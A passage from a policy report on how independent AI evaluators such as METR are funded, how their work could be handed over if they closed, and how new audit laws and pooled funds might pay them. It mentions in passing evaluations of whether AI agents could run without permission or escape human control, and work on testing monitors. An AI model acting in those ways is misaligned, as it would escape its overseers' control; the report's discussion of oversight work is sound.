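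The models in the overlap should range from weak to strong, because a change of tasks can shift weak and strong models' results in opposite directions. Weak models may be hard to find. METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models in its old series, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It could include two of the 14, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, only because it had run them on the new tasks while they were still available. If a successor waited a year to begin its overlap tests, many of the models it needed might be unavailable.

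The November update makes a handover even harder because its new tasks are far longer and some have no answer that a computer can check. For the task of designing evaluations, METR's employees and the successor's would both have to score the same designs without seeing each other's scores. If they disagreed, it would be hard to decide who was right.

### Who could take over?

Britain's AI Security Institute would find it technically easiest to take over METR's work, since METR's tasks already run on its platform. It has tested unreleased models and doesn't depend on donors, but ministers decide what it works on. In February 2025, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and put more emphasis on security and crime. The institute also says its evaluations aren't comprehensive and that it doesn't declare any system safe, so it would be poorly suited to judging whether a company's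 overall risk is low.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. When it took that name in June 2025, the department told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to make voluntary agreements with developers. Testing whether a model can break into computer networks fits those instructions better than investigating whether AI agents could run without permission inside Anthropic. For that investigation, CAISI would also need Anthropic's cooperation, just as METR does.

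Epoch AI could continue part of METR's work immediately. Together they built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR wrote that agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take humans weeks. Epoch also has its own index of AI capabilities, which forecasters have used to extend METR's chart. But Epoch isn't known to have had METR's kind of access to internal models. Nearly all its listed gifts come from Coefficient Giving, so if it took over METR's work, even more of the field would depend on that one funder.

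Other organisations could take over parts of METR's work. Redwood Research has worked with METR on testing monitoring systems, and Apollo Research has a team inside OpenAI. But no other organisation is known to have examined four developers' internal models in the same period, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report. If METR closed and a different evaluator replaced it at each company, the public might get four good reports but be unable to compare them.

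METR argues that regular assessments of whole companies are more promising than tests of one model just before release, and Apollo also thinks it is too late to start testing once a model is finished. If they are right, the work that would be hardest to replace is also becoming more important.

If METR closed, the field would struggle to absorb its work, because even with METR it can't test all the important models. In the summer of 2026, METR's tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a published time horizon, and METR warned that it could not promise to cover every release.

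#### Developers' own figures

Developers could fill part of the gap by publishing more about themselves. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The paper also reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models.

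Unlike METR's chart, these figures describe real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the data from OpenAI and Google show that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly that length, far below the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

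But OpenAI chooses the tasks, decides what counts as success and can stop publishing at any time. Naam says he uses little or no data from Anthropic because it hasn't released anything as detailed. METR's chart may be less realistic, but it covers rival companies with one method, and none of them controls it.

#### What users do when a test disappears

Users of an abandoned test tend to move to another one and may be unable to link their new results to their old ones, as with OpenAI's discontinued Evals product. In July 2025, Meta closed Papers with Code, a free website that collected benchmark results from thousands of machine learning papers. Its data had an open licence, so users could keep copies. The AI platform Hugging Face opened a page of popular new papers in its place, but the old tables of results, though still readable, received no new entries.

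Losing an evaluator's test is tolerable for a company choosing a chatbot, because it can run a new test on all the models it is considering. But a reader who wants to know whether AI agents inside Anthropic are becoming more dangerous has no other test to use.

### Planning for an orderly end

An organisation can stop without a crisis. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that makes software for forecasting and estimation, went into what it called maintenance mode in 2026, after about seven years. Its founder had taken a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, partly because limited computing budgets were holding QURI back.

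QURI has enough committed funding to pay for servers, software upkeep and bookkeeping for at least four years. It will keep its main tools running, apply security updates and review improvements that outsiders submit, but won't develop anything new. It is formally closing two projects that had already stopped working. The founder remains president of the board, and a couple of part-time contractors do the remaining work.

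An evaluator could keep its website and code online in the same way, probably for very little money. But QURI expects its upkeep costs to fall, and its users can keep making estimates with the same program for years. A time-horizon suite in maintenance mode would still work, but it would soon provide no information about the newest models. Four years of funding suits QURI, but an evaluator would do better to spend most of its last money in the first few months, on handing over its work.

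#### A reserve for the handover

An evaluator that decided to close might keep four researchers for three more months to run overlap tests and train a successor. At METR's advertised salaries, their base pay would total about $285,000 to $503,000, not including computing costs. That is between a quarter and a half of the reserve held by the hypothetical evaluator that set aside $1 million for winding down. Its directors would be tempted to spend the money on another month of looking for a funder. They would also have to persuade the researchers, who would have excellent job prospects, to stay until the end, perhaps with a bonus.

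#### A named successor

The evaluator could agree in advance who would receive its tasks and records. Sharing confidential material would also need the developers' agreement. The evaluator should ask for this when signing the access contract, while the developer still wants something from it. Developers might well refuse. Anthropic doesn't even let the rest of METR see what the embedded team sees, and it is unlikely to approve an organisation it hasn't vetted.

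Keeping an evaluator going also requires a successor who wants to take it over. When QURI announced its change, a reader offered to do so, at a cost of about $1 million over two years. QURI's founder replied that there wasn't much to take over apart from its software, because QURI had a simple brand, a small community and hardly any staff or intellectual property. He wasn't sure that working inside QURI would be better than starting something new. An evaluator with secret tasks and years of results has more to pass on, but if its staff had already left, a successor might have the same doubt.

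#### Shared tools and tasks

Open-source tools are the cheapest way to limit what is lost when an evaluator closes. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. METR has also moved to Inspect, so its tests no longer depend on a platform that only METR maintains. If METR closed, other organisations would at least know how to run the tools.

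Sharing tasks is riskier. If METR gave copies of its private tasks to Epoch and the AI Security Institute, the tasks would survive if any one of the three organisations closed. But each copy could leak, and METR might not find out until a model did suspiciously well. METR could reduce the risk by sharing only part of the suite, which would be enough for overlap tests but would leave the successor fewer tasks to continue with.

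Two evaluators could also routinely test the same models. If each ran its own suite on the same four models every year, a successor would already have the comparison it needs when one of them closed. Testing four models one after another would take METR at least four to eight weeks. Unreleased models would be more difficult, because testers already have to share limited connections to them, and a second evaluator would leave fewer for the first. If both evaluators relied on the same foundation for funding, they might close in the same year.

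### The case that little would be lost

Some critics think METR's chart has little value. Witkin argues that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity, because its tasks are so unlike real ones. Most involve no other people, no scarce resources and little punishment for mistakes. If he is right, losing the chart might even help, since, according to The Indian Express, researchers and Wall Street investors study it obsessively for signs of where AI is going.

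METR has been fairly open about these weaknesses. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote of the Opus 4.6 estimate, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The November update includes more open-ended tasks, which the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called a welcome change. Closing METR would stop that improvement, and investors would probably misread some other chart instead.

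A more radical criticism, from some people who want governments to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), is that an evaluation makes the world safer only if somebody has to act on a bad result. Evaluators cannot stop a release, and these critics know of no model that a developer has blocked, delayed or restricted because of an outside evaluation. In their view, donors pay for tests that developers get free, and developers can then advertise that they work with "independent" partners who need to stay on good terms with them.

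They also think evaluators put the burden of proof in the wrong place. If experts seriously disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its makers should have to show that it won't before they continue. Evaluators instead let the work go on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Testing also takes money and talent that could go into campaigning. On this view, little would be lost if METR closed, and its closure might do some good.

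Defenders of evaluation reply that AI laws do exist, including in the European Union, California and New York, and that evaluators' work helped bring some of them about. Legislatures can also require outside testing much more easily when there are organisations able to do it. Defenders accept that developers should be more cautious, but point out that where there is no law, the burden of proof already falls on whoever wants one, and closing METR would not move that burden to developers. American drug regulation grew in a similar way. In 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, Congress began requiring proof that medicines worked, and it could build on an existing regulator and earlier laws.

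The report on Anthropic's research speed provides evidence for both sides. Mother Jones calls it the most influential new evidence behind the growing alarm among people who work on AI safety, so it did not lull them. It also bears on a promise by Anthropic, which plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years' progress in one. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached that point, and METR's best guess is that it is close. But Anthropic wrote that rule itself, and no outsider can enforce it, which is the critics' main complaint.

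The critics are right that a warning is worth much less when nobody has to act on it. But it still has value, because campaigners and lawmakers need evidence, and a ban on dangerous systems would need someone to determine which systems were dangerous. It also seems optimistic to hope that METR's donors would pay for campaigning instead, given how many funders turned down the Center for AI Policy in 2025.

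## Will new laws and shared funds give evaluators a steady income?

New laws will probably create a lot of paid work for people who check AI developers, but most of it won't start until 2028 or later, and it may go to organisations other than those that now test models for dangers. Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest developers, California began setting up a system for approving auditors, and members of Congress proposed stricter rules. Several of these rules use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a private body that a government approves to check AI companies.

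| Rule | Who must be assessed | Who pays | From when | Could a small nonprofit qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Presumably the developer, which hires the auditor | 1 January 2028 | Probably, if it meets the competence and auditing standards |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The assessed company may pay | Criteria for IVOs due by 1 January 2028 | Yes, the law names nonprofits |
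| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Auditors pay a registration fee | 1 January 2029 | Yes, if it can afford the fee |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers above two size thresholds | The developer | A year after enactment at the earliest | Possibly, also as a subcontractor |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Presumably the developer | Already, for signatories | Yes, if it counts as qualified |
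| White House accord | Six companies, by their own promise | Unsettled | Signed 29 September 2026 | Unknown |

### Illinois: audits from 2028

Under Illinois SB 315, a large frontier developer is a company that develops models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and has annual gross revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it manages severe risks. It must also hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it is obeying the law and to assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that grows past the threshold after 2027 gets 90 days before the duty applies.

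The law also limits who may do the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions detailed requirements for competence and for screening out conflicts of interest. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This could affect Epoch AI, which invests in AI companies without naming them. If it held shares in a developer, it would probably have to sell them before auditing that developer.

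None of this excludes a small nonprofit, but the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which accounting firms already do as part of their business. AI evaluators have far fewer established standards and practices to follow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the standards for assessing frontier AI as nascent and notes that nearly every evaluation takes place under its own confidential contract.

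The audit also differs from METR's usual work, which tries to find out whether a company's AI agents could run without permission. An auditor checking compliance might look for proof that the company ran the tests its framework promised and that the right manager approved the results. A developer with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and pass such an audit. Crowell & Moring describe the Illinois audits as examining model risks and mitigations, so they may include some technical work. But an auditor could apparently meet much of the requirement by reading documents and interviewing staff.

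### California: approval without customers

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to work out how an auditor can become an independent verification organisation (IVO), and explicitly allows nonprofits and academic institutions to apply. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Each year, it must report any funding changes that could affect its independence.

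However, nobody has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, accurately calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework", but the law doesn't fund IVOs. The main incentive to hire one is legal. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court may consider that the developer had an audit done to a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't settle the case. Suppose a developer expects such lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year on average. A $2 million audit would then pay for itself if it reduced those costs by 4%. A developer that expects few lawsuits has little reason to buy an audit.

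The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The requirement covers free audits as well as paid ones. Tests unrelated to state law seem to fall outside it, so METR could probably keep publishing its research without registering.

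Registration could be expensive for a small organisation. The state may charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover all of that and only 20 auditors registered, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year. With 500 auditors, each would owe $10,000 to $20,000, so a fixed cost is hardest on a specialised field with few auditors. The real fee may be much lower, because the final law differs from the version behind that estimate and the state could cover part of the cost itself.

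### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further than either state. It is only a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to committees on 23 July 2026. It sets two thresholds, both measured over the previous three years:

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
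| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What it must buy | A yearly compliance audit | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |
| Minimum frequency | Every year | An IVO report every six months |

The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. The developer may pay for it, but the payment can't depend on the result. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes penalties under which a developer that skipped the audit could be fined up to $1 million a day. Few developers would risk that fine to avoid paying for an audit.

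The IVO's job is closer to METR's. It has to judge whether the developer's whole approach keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, including the risk from models that only the developer's staff use. A developer therefore couldn't pass just by following a weak framework.

Several parts of the bill would also make it harder for an IVO to sell a lenient report. The IVO would have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could order a second assessment to check the first, much as engineers went back to the factories in the Gujarat trial. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. An IVO that softened a report would thus be more likely to be caught, and if caught it would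 lose its whole business, not just one client. These rules could also make reports too harsh, because an IVO can protect its licence by listing every small weakness it finds.

The developer would still choose its IVO, though, which is the part of the Gujarat reform the bill leaves out.

Two other provisions could be worth more to an evaluator than the fee. One gives it a right to timely access, on request, to unredacted material, staff and systems, which developers can now refuse. The other protects an IVO from lawsuits over catastrophes involving a model it assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that immunity, a nonprofit with a few million dollars could not defend itself against claims for a billion-dollar disaster, and an insurer might charge a great deal to cover that risk.

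An evaluator shouldn't plan its budget around the bill, because federal proposals change quickly. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft in which the US government's testing body, CAISI, would license IVOs and all large frontier developers would have to retain one. The draft set the threshold at $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By July, the FRONTIER Act had moved licensing to the new Under Secretary and required IVOs only for the very largest companies. An evaluator that had based its budget on the June draft would have lost some of its expected customers within weeks.

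### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers don't have to sign it, but those that do are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, including after a model is on the market. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

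The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator makes closures more serious. If two or three of the few qualified organisations shut down, a developer could more easily claim that nobody suitable was available, and it would then have no duty to hire anyone. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because its IVO requirement starts only after the government has licensed an IVO with room for a client. If no suitable organisation applied, the requirement would never start.

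Six companies promised in the White House accord to use an outside evaluator, but the accord is voluntary, so a company could stop after a damning report. An Illinois developer would still have to hire somebody the next year. The accord's advantage is that companies can act on it immediately, which matters to an evaluator that is short of money now and can't wait for an audit contract in 2028.

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order from 2 June. It was still secret three months later, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Outside evaluators can hardly prepare for a role in the review process until they can read the framework.

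### Who could pay instead of the developer?

Under most of these rules, the developer still pays its own assessor. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can turn auditing into "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work. This restraint is to their credit, since many of the paper's contributors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo and AVERI, which could gain from a bigger market. The table compares the main options.

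| Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | How stable is the money? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee | The developer | Steady if a law requires audits, otherwise up to the developer | The assessor has a reason to please its client |
| An industry levy | The body that runs the levy | Steady while payment is compulsory | Developers may lobby for a small levy and a friendly administrator |
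| A pooled fund | The fund | Lasts as long as contributors keep paying | Contributors can leave, and one refusal can shut an evaluator out |
| A regulator's budget | The regulator | Lasts until the government changes its priorities | Politicians can redirect or cut it |
| Insurers | The insurer | Depends on developers buying cover | Insurers have little reason to care about damage above the policy limit |
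| Customers | The customer | Rises and falls with AI sales | Customers lack access to unreleased models and can wait for others to pay |

#### A common pot

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. It suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that invests $19 billion would pay about $9.5 million, and one that invests $100 billion would pay $50 million. The paper compares this with the average fee that S&P 500 companies (500 of the largest American firms) pay their auditors. A $50 million contribution would be more than three times the $15 million METR wanted for its main work in 2026.

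Under their plan, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them so that nobody spent too many years with one developer. Developers would have no say in who assessed them, unlike under the new laws.

New evaluators could still struggle to qualify. Koivula and Tlaie propose requiring a record of successful testing and strong security, which an evaluator may not have in its first year. Foundations would therefore still have to fund their early years, as Open Philanthropy did for Apollo.

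The proposed link to investment would make the fund grow with the industry, as intended, but also shrink in a crash. If the company that invests $100 billion halved its investment, its contribution would drop from $50 million to $25 million, probably at the same time as donors with AI shares became poorer. A fund could reduce this problem by saving some money in good years.

Developers have already paid into one shared fund, the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It combines company and philanthropic money, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding it. This shows that rivals will share the cost of a fund, but it is weaker evidence that they would let the fund's administrator decide who inspects them. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund independently at first. If the companies' own association can replace the administrator, an evaluator that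 relies on the fund still has reason to worry about offending those companies.

A compulsory levy would stop a company from leaving the fund after a bad report. The FRONTIER Act already contains a tiny levy, which would charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could extend these fees to pay for assessments. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion in some cases. Anthropic might not object, since it said when it hired Accenture that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

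#### Insurers

Industrial inspection in Germany began with a similar idea. Koivula and Tlaie describe a steam boiler explosion that killed one person at a brewery in 1865. Inspectors could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections weren't yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of a family of organisations that still inspect German cars.

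An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it wants an accurate assessment more than a flattering one. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider insurers natural employers of auditors. A developer could willingly accept this arrangement if a good assessment lowered its premium.

It works less well for the worst dangers, because an insurer pays only up to a limit. Take a policy that covers up to $1 billion, and two risks:

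| | Ordinary disaster | Extreme disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Damage | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| Average yearly damage | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Average yearly cost to the insurer | $10 million | $1 million |
| Most the insurer would pay to halve the chance | $5 million | $500,000 |

The extreme disaster does a hundred times more damage on average, but the insurer would pay only a tenth as much to prevent it. Insurers might therefore pay well for tests of whether a chatbot gives harmful medical advice but very little for tests of whether AI agents could escape human control.

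Boilers also explode one at a time, so an insurer can cover each loss with premiums from the others. But one flaw in a popular AI model could cause trouble for thousands of customers on the same day. Koivula and Tlaie see this as an obstacle and argue that insurance needs clear liability laws alongside it, since a developer that nobody can sue has little to insure. Insurers are also asking governments which AI risks they may exclude from ordinary policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle the question quickly.

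#### Taxpayers

Governments can pay for evaluation on a scale that few donors can. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which makes it several times larger than METR. A government can also pay private evaluators from a regulator's fund and choose which company each one assesses.

But governments can change what they ask of the bodies they fund, as happened to both the British institute and CAISI in 2025. CAISI is in a weaker position than its British counterpart. It has substantially fewer resources and, according to the Washington Examiner, exists because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, created it. The discussion draft would have written CAISI into law, making it harder for a later secretary to abolish, but Congress would still have set its budget each year. A private evaluator that relied on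 CAISI contracts would be less exposed to a donor losing interest, but an election could put its income at risk.

Governments can also pay for evaluations when they buy AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. A defence ministry has far more bargaining power than a single hospital, and could refuse to buy a model unless its developer gave an evaluator access. The developer would probably pay for the audit and add the cost to the price.

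### Will the money reach today's evaluators?

Fathom, which wants governments to license private evaluators, expects the federal bill to produce "a competitive market of independent verifiers". The argument is that a law would give evaluators customers who can't stop buying evaluations after a critical report, and that the chance of steady income would attract new organisations and investors. Fathom has already had some success with the idea in California, where the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of that bill.

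Even a few customers could provide a large income. If five very large developers each paid $5 million a year for their IVO assessments, the total would be $25 million, about three times what METR spent in 2024. A shortage of assessors could push the price up further. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government institutes, and they say these organisations couldn't immediately meet the demand if every developer wanted the most thorough audits.

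Five customers would be very few for a competitive market, though. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, one of the bill's sponsors praises it for covering only a "handful of companies". An IVO that served one of them would get all its assessment income from that company, so it would depend on a single payer even more than Epoch depends on Coefficient Giving. If it earned the same amount from all five, losing one would cost it a fifth of that income. Required audits make total demand more stable, but any one evaluator could still lose its share.

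#### The accountants' advantage

The rival prediction is that big accounting and consulting firms will take the new work, while research nonprofits continue to depend on donations. One sign of this is Anthropic's decision to pay Accenture. Another is how California's law, AB 1405, treats accounting firms. An ordinary AI auditor must meet new rules on independence and the contents of its reports, but a licensed accounting firm is deemed to meet them if it covers the required subjects and follows its own profession's standards. The firm must still register, and the accountancy board investigates it if the state finds that it has broken the rules.

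This is a modest advantage by itself, because the accountants' standards are demanding too. But a big firm already has departments that meet those standards, while a 30-person evaluator would have to write its procedures from scratch. The big firm can also spread the registration fee across many audits, and its clients' directors already know the firm.

Some of the rules favour the nonprofits. AB 1405 forbids an ordinary AI auditor to evaluate anything it designed or ran for the client. This doesn't affect an evaluator that sells only reports, but Apollo couldn't audit OpenAI's monitoring if it had built the system OpenAI was using. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to prove its independence from the AI industry. How strictly this applied would depend on the regulations, but a consulting firm that earns billions from installing AI could find it hard to prove. The bill also requires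 compliance auditors to have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier safety.

A large firm could meet that last condition by hiring an evaluator as a subcontractor, and the bill lets IVOs subcontract parts of their assessments. This may be the most likely outcome if the bill passes. The large firm would handle the client, the paperwork and the legal responsibility, and a specialist such as SecureBio would do the biological tests. If an IVO charged each developer $5 million and passed a fifth to one specialist, that specialist would get $1 million per developer, or $5 million if it somehow won the work for all five. That would be a good income for a small nonprofit. But the specialist would depend on a few large firms, which want to keep their clients, and would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO. It is less clear whether it would share the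 IVO's immunity from lawsuits.

METR has a further problem because its own rules forbid it to take money from AI companies. It could still become an IVO under California's law, which allows payment but doesn't require it, and it might want a federal licence for the right of access. It would then be doing compulsory work for some of the world's richest companies at its donors' expense. To earn anything from these laws, METR would have to relax its rule or find someone else to pay, such as a regulator or a pooled fund, though a fund financed by developers might not satisfy the rule.

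The laws passed so far therefore seem to fit the second prediction better. The Illinois audits are mostly about compliance, which accounting firms do well, and the developers will choose and pay the auditors. The federal bill would leave more room for specialists. Neither measure would pay for METR's time-horizon chart or a report comparing four rival developers, because no single client is required to buy them. Donors will have to keep funding such work even if every proposal passes.

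They will also have to keep evaluators open in the meantime. The hypothetical evaluator that lost the funder providing 80% of its money had enough left for seven and a half months, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Evaluators that run out of money in 2027 will close before the law brings them any customers.
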